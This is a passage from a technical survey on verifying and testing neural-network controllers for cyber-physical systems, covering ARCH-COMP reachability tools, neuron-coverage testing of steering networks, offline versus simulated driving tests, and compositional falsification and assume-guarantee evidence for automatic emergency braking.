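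Programs use several remedies, often together. One is the zonotope, a set described with shared variables instead of separate ranges. In the example, the program writes x as a variable e between −1 and 1, and u as −0.5e, so their sum is exactly 0.5e.

A real network isn't linear, so the program has to add an error term. Suppose it can prove only that u is within 0.02 of −0.5x. Each step then halves the old range and adds 0.02. After ten steps the range is ±0.041, which is larger than the true ±0.001 but far smaller than ±58. The program has to carry every new error term through the later steps. To stay fast, it must eventually merge some of them, which discards part of the correlation. CORA, a program from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes, which can also represent sets with curved edges.

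A Taylor model describes the current state as a polynomial in the initial state, plus an interval that bounds the error. This is useful for the curved paths that equations of motion often produce. CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models for the plant with the linear bounds for the network, so it preserves some of the dependence across the two. The amount of computation depends on the polynomial's degree. With 12 state variables, a polynomial of degree one has 13 coefficients, while one of degree five can have 6,188. The program needs one polynomial for each variable. A third program, JuliaReach, used degree one in the state variables.

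The simplest remedy is to split the initial set into smaller pieces and analyse each separately. A smaller piece starts with a smaller error, though the error still grows by the same factor. If the program in the example ignores the correlation, it needs 58 pieces to keep the final range within ±1. With six such variables it would need 58⁶ pieces, or about 38 billion, so splitting is practical mainly as a supplement to the other methods.

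### ARCH-COMP in 2026

Sasaki and colleagues report on four programs: CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax. The 12 benchmarks were the same as in the previous year, when NNV also took part (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). Some benchmarks have several controllers or starting conditions, so there were 23 tasks in all. Together, the programs verified 14 tasks and found violations in seven, including five of the VerticalCAS tasks. Two remained undecided.

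The times in the harder cases vary widely:

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor climbs to a set height and stays there | 33 s | 3,466 s | Undecided |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary controller | 412 s | 135 s | Undecided |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, controller trained for robustness | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Double pendulum stays within limits, "less robust" controller | Undecided | 67 s | 825 s |

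The quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, has a state of 12 variables. A network with three layers of 64 neurons adjusts its controls ten times a second for five seconds. The initial position and velocity can each vary by up to 0.4 in either direction along all three axes. CROWN-Reach divided this set of initial states into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the property only when each of the six quantities varied by no more than 0.004, which reduces the set to a trillionth of its original volume. No program was best on every problem, since CORA was by far the fastest on the quadrotor but could not solve the double pendulum problem.

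The two robot controllers have the same architecture but different training. The developers trained the second on sets of states instead of single states, so that its output would vary less under small disturbances. This reduced CORA's verification time from nearly seven minutes to about two seconds. Designers can therefore remove part of the difficulty of closed-loop verification, provided they know that the system will need to be verified.

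In the first undecided task, one spacecraft approaches another and must, for 40 seconds, obey a speed limit that falls as it gets closer. Simulations suggest that the controller is safe, but CORA's reachable set grows too large to prove it. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure to the nonlinear speed limit, though the starting conditions probably contribute. In the worst case, the spacecraft begins at 0.396 metres per second where the limit is 0.403, so overestimating its speed by 2% would make the proof fail. When JuliaReach started with half the range of starting velocities, it verified the property under the same nonlinear limit in seven seconds.

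The other undecided task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so the program must bound the network 500 times in succession. CORA succeeded only after each of the four initial ranges was cut to 40% of its width, which leaves under 3% of the original set. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent control steps make the bounds too loose.

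The four returning programs reached essentially the same verdicts as in 2025. JuliaReach became faster, for example cutting its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14, but it did not settle more tasks. Only two tasks remained that no program had settled, so there was little left to gain, though the unchanged verdicts could also be a sign of stagnation. Harder benchmarks would be a better test of progress, and Sasaki and colleagues ask for larger networks and more complex plants.

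### One common format and one missing format

VNN-COMP has standard file formats for the network and the property. Matthew Daggitt announced a second version of the property format, VNN-LIB, on the mailing list *vnn-list* in December 2025. The new version has a formal grammar and can express properties that involve several networks or nonlinear conditions. All the regular benchmarks in 2026 were available in this version.

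A common format makes it easier to enter the competition. The runner-up in 2026 was vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The team included Stanley Bak, who is experienced in writing verifiers, and a team without that experience might not have managed it. Still, having thousands of machine-readable tasks, many with known answers from previous years, must make a verifier much easier to develop and check.

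ARCH-COMP has no equivalent for closed loops. The organisers share the networks in a standard format, but they provide the equations of motion as program code and the specifications as plain text, so developers have to assemble the loop themselves. For VerticalCAS, which switches between nine networks, the teams behind CORA and JuliaReach had to write custom algorithms.

Assembling the loop by hand can also change the verification result. In one benchmark, a network must bring a pendulum into a certain range within half a second and keep it there until the one-second mark. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verified this for a controller that updates its output every 0.05 seconds. immrax cannot handle such periodic updates, so its developers assumed that the network reacts continuously, and they found a violation. The two results are compatible because they concern different systems. Sasaki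 and colleagues suggest a single file that would specify the control period and the connection between network and plant along with the property. immrax still couldn't handle periodic updates, but the file would make the difference between the models obvious.

### How far apart are the two levels?

The number of parameters is a poor measure of the distance between the levels. VGGNet16 has roughly 2,000 times as many as the docking controller, which has about 68,000. But VGGNet16 has to recognise objects from 150,528 colour values, whereas no controller in ARCH-COMP has more than 12 inputs. A proof for the docking controller would also cover a wide set of starting positions and 40 seconds of movement, while one for VGGNet16 would cover only the label of one slightly altered photograph.

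The two competitions also overlap, because some VNN-COMP benchmarks include the motion of the plant in the network. In one of them, cersyve, the verifier checks whether a region of states contains no violations and whether every step from inside the region ends inside it. If both are true, a system that starts in the region never leaves it, so checking a single step establishes safety for all time. This avoids step-by-step analysis, in which the computed sets of states grow. However, somebody first has to find a suitable region, usually by training another network to describe it. The cersyve systems also have at most six state variables. Another benchmark replaces the equations of motion of a quadrotor moving in a plane with a small network that approximates them, so a proof applies to the approximation.

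The more important difference is that in all 12 ARCH-COMP benchmarks, the network receives the plant's state directly, with no camera or state estimator in between. The quadrotor's network, for example, gets the exact height, speed and tilt, which a real quadrotor would have to estimate from its sensors.

A bounded measurement error would be easy to add to the one-variable example. If the controller misjudges x by up to 0.1, its output is wrong by up to 0.05, and the range of x settles at ±0.1 instead of shrinking to zero. A program that tracks correlations could prove this with one extra error term per step. Justifying the bound is harder, as with the aircraft, especially when the measurement comes from a perception network. Robustness proofs like those in VNN-COMP can't justify it, because they don't cover the range of scenes that a moving camera records.

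## Coverage-guided testing of steering networks, and whether it predicts driving failures

A network that steers from camera images is hard to specify, and therefore hard to verify, because nobody can write down the correct steering angle for every scene the camera might record. Researchers mostly test such networks instead. Since 2017, many have judged how thorough a test is by counting the neurons it activates, but this count predicts faults poorly. A low average error on recorded images also does not reliably show that the network will keep a car in its lane.

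### From lines of code to neurons

Software testers measure coverage to find which parts of a program they have not tested. The simplest measure, statement coverage, is the share of the program's statements that run in at least one test. Tests cannot reveal a fault in a line that never runs. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that fails for only one input out of about four billion. Random tests would almost certainly miss it, but a coverage report would at least show that one branch had never run.

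Statement coverage is of little use for testing a neural network because the network runs the same few lines of code for every image, and its behaviour depends on the learned numbers that code uses. Pei and colleagues ran ten random inputs through each of 15 networks. The inputs executed every line of code in all 15 but activated at most 34% of the neurons, and only 2.5 to 3.9% in three networks that steer cars.

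They therefore proposed to count neurons instead of lines. For a set of tests T and a threshold t:

neuron coverage = (number of neurons whose output exceeds t on at least one test in T) ÷ (number of neurons in the network)

A constructed network with four neurons shows how little full coverage can mean. Its two inputs are the bend in the road, p, which runs from −1 (sharp left) to 1 (sharp right), and the brightness of the image, b, from −1 (dark) to 1 (bright). The neurons compute max(0, p), max(0, −p), max(0, b) and max(0, −b), so they respond to right bends, left bends, bright images and dark images, respectively.

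The steering command should equal p. But suppose the right bends in the training data were mostly bright and the left bends mostly dark, and the network learned to use brightness as a clue. Its command is p + 2b, limited to the range from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right).

| Test | Active neurons | p + 2b | Command | Correct command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright right bend (p = 1, b = 1) | Right, bright | 3 | 1 | 1 |
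| Dark left bend (p = −1, b = −1) | Left, dark | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| Bright left bend (p = −1, b = 1) | Left, bright | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The first two tests activate all four neurons, and the network passes both. On a bright left bend, the network steers fully right, but testing this case activates no new neurons, so a tester who relies on coverage has no reason to try it.

### DeepXplore's search for disagreement

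A tester also needs to know the right answer for each test, and labelling images by hand is expensive. DeepXplore avoids hand labelling by comparing several networks trained for the same task. If one disagrees with the others, at least one is probably wrong. This method misses errors that all the networks share.

The program generates its tests as follows:

1. It takes an unlabelled image to which all the networks assign the same label, c.
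2. It picks one network, j, and one neuron, n, that no test has activated yet.
3. It changes the image in small steps to increase the sum Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂fₙ(x). Here Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to label c, and fₙ(x) is the output of neuron n. The first term keeps the other networks at the old label, the second moves network j away from it, and the third activates the neuron. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these aims.
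4. When network j disagrees with the others, the program saves the image as a test and moves on to the next one.

The user can restrict the changes to realistic ones, such as darkening the whole image or adding small black patches that resemble dirt on the lens.

Pei and colleagues tried this on five datasets: handwritten digits, general photographs, driving images, PDF files and Android apps. They used three networks for each dataset, and the fifteen networks had 132,057 neurons in total. The driving images came from a public competition by the online school Udacity, and the three driving networks were variants of a design by Nvidia. From 2,000 starting images, the program found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each driving network. Retraining digit classifiers on images that caused disagreements improved their accuracy by up to 3%.

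In one example, a network steers left at a bend but steers right, towards the guardrail, when the image is slightly darker. Pei and colleagues describe this as a crash, but they inferred it from one steering command, since the experiment used single images and no real or simulated car.

### Ranges and pairs of neurons

Researchers soon proposed criteria that are harder to satisfy. DeepGauge, a set of criteria from 2018, also measures how strongly each neuron responds. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines three of these criteria. Two use the range between each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data. One divides this range into k sections and counts how many the tests reach, and the other counts outputs outside the range. The third counts the neurons that were among the k most active in their layer at least once.

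Dividing each neuron's range into sections might not expose the fault in the four-neuron network. A tester could try every degree of brightness on sharp right bends, every degree of darkness on sharp left bends, and every bend at normal brightness. These tests would cover every section for every neuron, and the network would pass them all.

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun et al., 2018) instead measures coverage over pairs of neurons. It adapts modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which aviation standards require for the most critical aircraft software. MC/DC calls for tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. In the network version, covering a pair takes two tests between which one neuron switches on or off, no other neuron in its layer does, and a chosen neuron in the next layer also switches.

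This criterion would expose the fault. To cover the neuron that responds to brightness, the tester would have to find a bend where brighter light alone changes the command from left to right, which should never happen. But a correct network would have no such pair of tests, so full coverage would be impossible. The number of neuron pairs to cover also grows quickly, since two adjacent layers of 1,000 neurons each have a million. According to *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021), the tool DeepConcolic, which generates tests for these criteria, supports only classifiers. Steering networks output a number, though according to the tutorial, it should often be possible to extend the approach to them.

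### Does more coverage find more faults?

DeepXplore searches for disagreement and coverage at the same time, so its thousands of failures don't show that coverage helped. Pei and colleagues tested this by running the search on handwritten digits with and without the coverage term:

| Run | Disagreements without coverage term | With coverage term | Change in average pixel distance |
|---|---|---|---|
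| 1 | 871 | 776 | +19% |
| 2 | 789 | 680 | +30% |
| 3 | 734 | 658 | +7% |

Seeking coverage led to fewer failures, but Pei and colleagues argue that the purpose of coverage is variety, because a tester can produce any number of failing images by making tiny changes to one of them. They measured variety by the average distance between the pixels of the new image and those of the original, and this distance increased. However, the program in this experiment could only brighten or darken whole images, so the distance mostly reflects how much the brightness changed and is not evidence that the program found more kinds of fault.

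Their better argument is that different content activates different neurons. In a network with 268 neurons, an image of a digit activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, while images of two different digits shared 46. A varied test set therefore tends to have high coverage. But a test set with high coverage isn't necessarily varied, because a program can also raise coverage by distorting images in ways that no camera would.

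Later studies gave further reasons to doubt coverage metrics. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported the result stated in its title. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) compared neuron coverage, the DeepGauge criteria and the MC/DC variant, and found many of them insensitive to defects and to the variety of the tests. One of these critics, Sun, had helped develop the MC/DC variant.

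*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that high coverage means the tests exercise the features the network learned in training, so a test set may reach it merely by sharing the training data's biases. This objection would apply even to a better criterion. In the four-neuron example, the two tests repeated the misleading link between brightness and direction found in the training data. If a network never learned to recognise cyclists at night, it may have no neuron whose inactivity would reveal the gap.

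Statement coverage in ordinary programs has a similar weakness, since it cannot reveal code that a programmer forgot to write, but testers still find it useful. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) relies on the analogy between statement and neuron coverage, arguing that a program's tests are more likely to find problems when they cover more statements. Low neuron coverage can show that the tests leave much of a network idle. But high coverage is weaker evidence for a network than for a program, because a programmer chose what each line of code does, while a neuron's effect depends on how active it is and on what the other neurons are doing.

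### Good steering on images, bad steering on the road

All these criteria apply to single images. In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues call testing on such images offline testing. In online testing, the network drives a real or simulated car in a closed loop. They note that research on testing neural networks had dealt far more with offline testing, partly because it needs only a set of labelled images.

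Their experiment used two networks from the Udacity competition, Autumn and Chauffeur, and 50 scenarios in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. The offline and online verdicts differed in 44% of the scenarios for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) then added a third network, Komanda, and increased the number of scenarios to 90.

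For the offline test, the simulator produced a series of images along the road and calculated the correct steering angle for each. A network passed if its average error was below 2.5 degrees. For the online test, the network steered the car through the same scenario and passed if the car stayed within about one metre of the centre of its lane.

| | Autumn | Chauffeur | Komanda |
|---|---|---|---|
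| Passed both tests | 13 | 18 | 13 |
| Passed offline, failed online | 40 | 57 | 53 |
| Failed offline, passed online | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Failed both tests | 36 | 15 | 23 |
| Share of scenarios with different verdicts | 46% | 63% | 60% |

Failing offline was a reliable warning, since 74 of those 76 cases also failed online. In the two exceptions, the road was too short for the car to drift far enough to fail. Passing offline gave very little assurance, since 150 of the 194 cases that passed (77%) failed online, not much below the 83% failure rate across all cases.

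The networks drove so badly partly because of their training. The scenarios included snow, rain and fog, but the recorded images on which the networks had scored well were all taken in sunny weather. Weather does not explain why the two tests gave different results, though, because both used the same scenarios.

The offline limit is a more serious problem. Ul Haq and colleagues set it at 2.5 degrees, intending it to match a drift of one metre in 2.7 seconds at 30 kilometres per hour. That figure fits a car travelling in a straight line at 2.5 degrees to the lane. But a car whose front wheels are turned by a constant angle follows a curve, so its sideways drift grows with the square of the distance travelled. If the angles refer to the front wheels and the axles are 2.7 metres apart, an error of 2.5 degrees moves the car about four metres sideways in 2.7 seconds, and an error of 0.6 degrees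 moves it one metre. The offline test was therefore probably too lenient, which would exaggerate the disagreement. Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving the limit to 1.25 degrees changes the counts but not their conclusion.

### How small errors add up

In one scenario, the steering error was below one degree in every image, but the car still ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. The same calculation shows how. If a network always steers one degree too far to the left, the car drifts about 1.6 metres in 2.7 seconds. If the error alternates between left and right with every frame, at 20 frames per second, the car drifts only about three centimetres. The average size of the error is one degree in both cases, so the offline test gives both networks the same score.

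In a closed loop, the network's steering affects the images it receives next, so once the car has drifted, its camera records the lane from an unusual position. A network that has learned to steer back will correct the drift without harm, but one that hasn't may make larger errors that take the car into even less familiar positions. Images recorded from a well-driven car contain few such views, so an offline test on them hardly measures a network's ability to recover.

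Simulation is slow, so Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions under which the offline test would be good enough, such as a certain type of road or weather. They tested more than 700 scenarios, which took about 350 hours. No rule for predicting agreement between the offline test and simulation was right more than 71% of the time, and the rules differed from one network to the next.

### Measuring the error just before the failure

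Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, dispute the finding that offline tests miss most failures. Stocco had earlier helped to write *Mind the Gap!* (2021), which calls offline testing of driving networks "ineffective in production". The 2023 paper makes two main objections to the experiment by Ul Haq and colleagues:

- Averaging the error over a whole drive can hide a few seconds of bad steering among minutes of good steering.
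- The correct angles came from an autopilot that stayed in its lane. Once the network's car had drifted, its camera recorded different images, for which the autopilot's angles were no longer correct.

Stocco and colleagues trained new versions of Autumn and Chauffeur to drive a Donkey Car, a small radio-controlled vehicle, around an 11-metre track and a simulated copy of it. The training data included drives in which the car nearly left the road, so that the networks would learn to recover. To cause failures, they corrupted the camera images with effects such as fog, blur and noise. They measured the steering error only in the last three seconds before the car left the road. For each image from those seconds, they found the most similar image in the training data and took the human driver's steering angle for that image as correct.

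With this method, the offline and online verdicts agreed in simulation in 94% of cases for Autumn and 100% for Chauffeur, and on the physical car in 83% and 86%. When Stocco and colleagues averaged the error over whole drives, as in the original experiment, the offline test missed 11 of 18 simulated failures for Autumn and 9 of 18 for Chauffeur, according to their table, though the paper's text gives somewhat different rates.

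Some disagreements on the physical car came from differences in driving style. For example, the network sometimes began to turn a few frames before the human driver did. The offline test counted this as an error, but the car stayed safely on the track.

These results support the claim that steering errors are usually large just before a failure, but they do not show that an offline test could have predicted the failure, because the car has to drive off the road before anyone knows which three seconds to examine. The images also came from the failed drive, so they included unusual views that recorded test sets lack. The method requires a labelled image from nearly the same place, which is easy to find on an 11-metre track but not on public roads. Finally, the corrupted images may have caused large errors immediately, unlike the small errors that built up in some of the PreScan scenarios.

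The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. An offline test can recognise dangerous steering if it includes the right images, but obtaining those images for a given network may require running it in a closed loop. Stocco and colleagues recommend offline testing as an early step, not as a replacement for driving tests. They also cite a 2018 study by Codevilla and colleagues, which found that two networks with similar offline errors could differ substantially in how well they drove in the CARLA simulator.

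### Covering scenarios instead of neurons

Online tests also need a measure of thoroughness, and one option is to count combinations of driving conditions. Ul Haq and colleagues described each scenario by 32 attributes, such as road type, weather and the car's speed. They chose their 90 scenarios so that every possible pair of values, such as snow and a curved road, occurred at least once.

Covering every pair of conditions requires a test with a left bend in bright light, which would have exposed the fault in the four-neuron network. Pair coverage can still miss faults that appear only when three conditions occur together, such as a left bend, a wet road and an oncoming car. Testing every combination of all 32 attributes would take more than 2³² (over four billion) scenarios. At half an hour each, that is about 245,000 years of simulation.

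*System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, instead defines coverage on an abstract model of the driving system's behaviour. The user chooses a coverage criterion, formal methods generate scenarios that satisfy it, and the CARLA simulator runs them. The program then checks the simulated behaviour against the specification. Testers can also search directly for unsafe runs, but *Reinforcement learning for online testing of autonomous driving systems* (2024) found that one published search method did no better than random scenarios until its learning algorithm was revised.

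The advantage of scenario coverage is that it tests whole drives, in which errors can accumulate and the car can recover or fail to. But like falsification, it gives no failure rate for real traffic. It also depends on the list of attributes, which Ul Haq and colleagues compiled from the Udacity images and their simulator's settings. Pei and colleagues mention a Tesla that hit a white trailer because its software failed to recognise it against a bright sky. Scenario coverage would require a test of that case only if the list already included trailer colour and sky brightness.

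## Emergency braking: searching for failures and combining evidence from parts

Testing every pair of driving conditions spreads tests evenly, but a network's mistakes endanger the car in only some of those conditions. Research on automatic emergency braking shows how to concentrate tests on the dangerous ones. The system's main requirement is simple, to brake when a collision is near, but its reliance on a camera makes a complete proof infeasible. Researchers have therefore searched for failures in simulation and, more recently, combined tests of some parts with proofs and assumptions about others. In the most detailed of these analyses, most of the remaining doubt concerns the car's estimate of the distance ahead.

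### Turning a requirement into a number

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. In this language, the requirement that a car never hits the obstacle in front of it is

G[0,T] (dist(t) > 0)

where dist(t) is the gap at time t and G means "at every moment", here from 0 to T. The logic also assigns each run a margin. For this formula, the margin is the smallest gap during the run. If a car brakes from 40 metres away and stops 6 metres short, the margin is 6. If the rule demands a gap of more than 5 metres, the margin of the same run is 1. A negative margin means that the run violated the requirement.

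The margin for "A and B" is the smaller of the two margins, and the margin for "at some moment" is the largest value over time instead of the smallest. A search program can then try to push the margin below zero. When a formula covers both distance and speed, this method compares metres with metres per second, so the result depends on the choice of units. The margin for the gap also doesn't reflect how fast the car is going when it hits something.

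### A perfect classifier and a blind one

Searching over all possible camera images is hopeless. A colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million colour values, so there are 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible pictures. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, avoid most of this search by first asking when the classifier's answer matters:

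1. They replace the image classifier with a perfect one and simulate the car from many combinations of initial speed and distance. This requires no images. If the car crashes even now, the classifier is not to blame.
2. They repeat the simulations with a classifier that is always wrong, so it never recognises the obstacle. If the car stops in time anyway, for example because it is slow, the classifier's mistakes do no harm.
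3. They keep the combinations in which the car is safe with the perfect classifier and crashes with the other. They call this set the region of uncertainty.
4. They search only this region for pictures that the real classifier gets wrong.
5. They run the complete simulation with those pictures, because a wrong label may still be harmless.

Step 4 generates pictures of one car on one desert road, varying the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness rather than individual pixels. Three numbers therefore describe each picture. The program picks values that fill this three-dimensional space evenly, since purely random points leave gaps. It then interpolates between the results to map where the classifier is likely to fail.

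The second step assumes that constant error is the worst case. This is plausible for braking, where detecting the obstacle some of the time should be better than never detecting it. It is less plausible for a system like ACAS Xu, where an advisory that changes at the wrong moment can be worse than no advisory. The requirement also does not cover false alarms, so a car that brakes when there is no obstacle would still satisfy it.

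### Harmful and harmless mistakes

The main experiment used a simulated car with radar that measured distances up to 30 metres. Beyond that range, the car relied on a camera and an image classifier, which could put the braking system into a warning mode. The obstacle was a stationary car up to 60 metres away, and the simulated car's initial speed was at most 40 miles per hour. Dreossi and colleagues tested two classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3. AlexNet tended to recognise a car in either lane but miss one in the middle of the road.

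They then ran the braking simulation with pictures that AlexNet had misclassified:

| Initial speed (mph) | Initial distance (m) | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | −24.60 | Collision |
| 27 | 45 | −23.86 | Collision |
| 31 | 56 | −24.38 | Collision |
| 24 | 35 | 7.40 | Safe |
| 25 | 45 | 7.67 | Safe |
| 28 | 50 | 9.93 | Safe |

The large negative margins suggest that the simulation continued after the impact and the car passed through the obstacle. When the obstacle in the second case moved to one side of the road, AlexNet recognised it and the margin rose to 9.09. Inception-v3 made an isolated mistake on a car 4.88 metres away, but the mistake had no effect because the radar covers that distance.

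The controller, as well as the classifier, contributed to the collisions. A car travelling at 25 miles per hour can stop within the radar's 30-metre range by braking gently, at about 2.1 metres per second squared. The simulated controller must therefore have braked too late or too weakly after the radar detected the obstacle. At that speed, starting five metres further away changed the result from a collision to a stop with more than seven metres to spare, so small differences in when the controller changed mode may have determined the outcome.

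Each of these tests also specified a single picture. At 25 miles per hour, the car takes about 0.9 seconds to go from 40 metres to 30, during which a real camera might record 27 frames. The danger depends on whether the classifier misses the car ahead in nearly all of those 27 frames, as with the two detectors that each miss 1% of frames.

In a second experiment, which used sequences of images, Dreossi and colleagues trained a network to detect cows on the road in a driving simulator. The network labelled 95% of its validation images correctly. They varied the cow's position, its orientation and the amount of red in the image, and found a cluster of images in which the network missed the cow. Most of the simulations with misclassified images ended in a collision.

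Dreossi and colleagues suggest that the same division could also support a proof of safety if a verifier checked the two simplified systems, while another method covered the whole region of uncertainty. They leave this to future work.

### From searching to combining evidence

In 2019, Dreossi, Seshia and colleagues presented two tools for this kind of testing. Scenic is a programming language for describing a distribution of scenes, such as a car ahead with a random width in random weather. VerifAI is a toolkit that searches for failures. In *ScenicProver* (2025), Vin, Horowitz and colleagues point out that both tools treat the system as a single block, so engineers have to repeat the tests after any change.

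ScenicProver divides the system into components and gives each one an assume-guarantee contract, which states what the component promises as long as certain assumptions hold. A run satisfies the contract if the promise is kept or an assumption fails. In the braking example, three main contracts form a chain:

- The perception system reports the distance to the car ahead with an error of at most 0.1 metres.
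- If the reported distance is below a danger threshold, the control system brakes fully.
- When the control system brakes fully, the car's speed falls by a fixed amount at each time step until it stops.

Each contract needs evidence, and ScenicProver accepts three kinds. The first is a set of simulations on randomly drawn scenes, which gives a lower bound on the probability that the contract holds. The second is a mathematical proof in Lean 4, a language whose software checks every step. The third is an assumption that the user takes from elsewhere, such as a manufacturer's specification.

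The program then combines the results. If one contract holds with probability at least p₁ and another with probability at least p₂, both hold together with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. This bound covers the worst case, in which the two never fail in the same run. The confidence levels multiply, provided the evidence for each contract is independent. Finally, somebody must prove that the contracts together imply the requirement for the whole car. Vin and colleagues wrote this proof by hand in the braking study because it involves nonlinear arithmetic with rounding, which no algorithm can decide in every case.

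### What the 94.59% guarantee covers

The car in this study has a radar, a laser sensor and a camera that is supposed to use machine learning. The radar's guarantee applies if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser's applies if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. The perception system reports the median of the three distances. If two of them are within 0.1 metres of the truth, so is the median, however wrong the third is. Given the two guarantees, Vin and colleagues could therefore prove the perception contract for wide cars in good weather, which made up about 35% of the scenes, and they spent eight hours simulating the rest.

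For comparison, they also spent eight hours testing perception across all scenes without using the guarantees:

| | Without sensor guarantees | With sensor guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs | 3,594 | 3,643 |
| Runs counted as safe without simulation | 0 | 1,876 |
| Perception failures | 220 | 197 |
| Lower bound for perception | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Assumed lower bound for brakes | 99% | 99% |
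| Lower bound for the whole system | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The final lower bound is 95.59 + 99 − 100 = 94.59%, with 99.8% confidence, meaning that the procedure gives a correct lower bound at least 99.8% of the time. Vin and colleagues report that the method reached a better bound in 15 minutes than the comparison test did in eight hours.

The published counts give some reason to doubt this gain. If perception never fails for wide cars in good weather, about 3.6% of all runs should fail. In the comparison test, which drew from the same scenes, 6.1% failed, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Either the simulated sensors sometimes failed to meet their guarantees, or the two tests differed in some other way. In the first case, part of the improvement would rest on an assumption that does not always hold in the simulator.

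The tests count a run as failed if the reported distance is ever wrong by more than 0.1 metres. The requirement is a gap of more than 5 metres, and such an error often won't bring the cars that close, so the guarantee also doesn't mean that the car may crash in 5.41% of runs. Testing the gap directly might have given a higher bound, but the comparison test also measured perception. The conditions are also mild. The car starts from rest, and neither car goes faster than 5.4, presumably in metres per second (about 19 kilometres per hour).

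The most serious limitation is that the study uses no neural network. The simulated camera outputs the true distance plus a little random noise. Vin and colleagues also leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. Their study therefore demonstrates a way to combine evidence but provides little evidence of how well a real detector would perform.

A second study, of a drone flying along a wall in wind, gives a clearer comparison because ordinary testing and ScenicProver both tested the requirement for the whole drone. In eight hours, ordinary testing completed 1,752 flights without a failure, which gives a lower bound of 99.61% on the probability of a safe flight, with 99.9% confidence. ScenicProver simulated 1,738 flights and counted another 1,980 as safe because they fell within the conditions covered by proofs and assumptions, which raised the bound to 99.81%. When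 every test passes, the bound depends only on the number of runs, so doubling that number roughly halves the failure rate that the tests cannot rule out.

### Proofs for braking controllers

A reachability proof covers every run from a given set of starting states and needs no probability. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017) uses this approach for emergency braking with two or three vehicles. It runs hundreds of verification experiments to map which combinations of speed, braking behaviour, reaction time and uncertainty about position are safe. For the unsafe combinations, it computes how severe the accident would be, which the margin in a falsification search does not measure.

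In *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, Tran, Cai and colleagues verified a neural-network braking controller that had learned by trial and error in simulation, guided by a numerical reward. Their method represents the reachable states with star sets, which resemble the zonotopes described earlier but allow additional linear constraints on the shared variables. Star sets suit ReLU networks because a star set can represent a flat-sided region exactly, and a ReLU network is linear on each of many such regions. The program extends the range of initial conditions step by step until it can no longer establish safety.

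This result is stronger than ScenicProver's bound in one respect, because it allows no failures within the verified range. But like the ARCH-COMP proofs, it covers only the controller and a model of the car's motion, not the camera.

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, extended closed-loop verification of emergency braking to a controller that takes images as input. They replaced the real camera with a second network trained to generate images from the car's state. The generator, the controller and the equations of motion then form a single calculation of the car's next state from its current one, so the verifier no longer has to model real scenes.

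An earlier method for such systems could not prove any state safe in this example. It treated the controller's output as independent of the state and rounded the reachable set outwards to a grid after every step, so the errors grew as in the one-variable loop. Cai and colleagues kept the connection between state and output and joined several steps into one large network, which reduced the rounding. They could then analyse the safety of sets of states for networks with convolutional and transformer layers, which are common in modern vision systems. They acknowledge that a proof about generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world.

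### Handing over to a simple backup

Engineers can also leave the network unverified and limit what it can do. In the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, a complex controller drives the machine while a monitor tracks the machine's state. If the machine nears an unsafe state, the monitor hands control to a simpler, verified controller. A related device called a shield blocks or changes individual unsafe commands. The backup only has to keep the car safe, so it can be as simple as full braking. Rueß (2022), in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, notes that safety engineering usually relies on a human operator as the last resort, as with aircraft autopilots. A verified backup could take over part of that role.

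The monitor must decide early enough, however, and its decision depends on an estimate of the car's state. Suppose a car approaches a stationary van at 15 metres per second. The brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and then slow the car by 7.5 metres per second every second. The distance it needs is

15 × 0.2 + 15² ÷ (2 × 7.5) = 18 metres.

Suppose the estimated gap is 2 metres too long and the estimated speed is 1 metre per second too low. The monitor calculates that 15.9 metres are enough and waits until the estimated gap has shrunk to that length. The true gap is then 13.9 metres, and the car hits the van at about 8 metres per second, or 28 kilometres per hour, even though the backup controller behaves exactly as proved.

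The monitor can allow for such errors by treating the gap as 2 metres shorter and the speed as 1 metre per second higher than estimated. If the estimates are exact, it brakes only about 4 metres earlier than necessary. This works as long as the errors stay within those limits, but if the detector misses the van completely, the monitor has no estimated gap to correct and does not brake.

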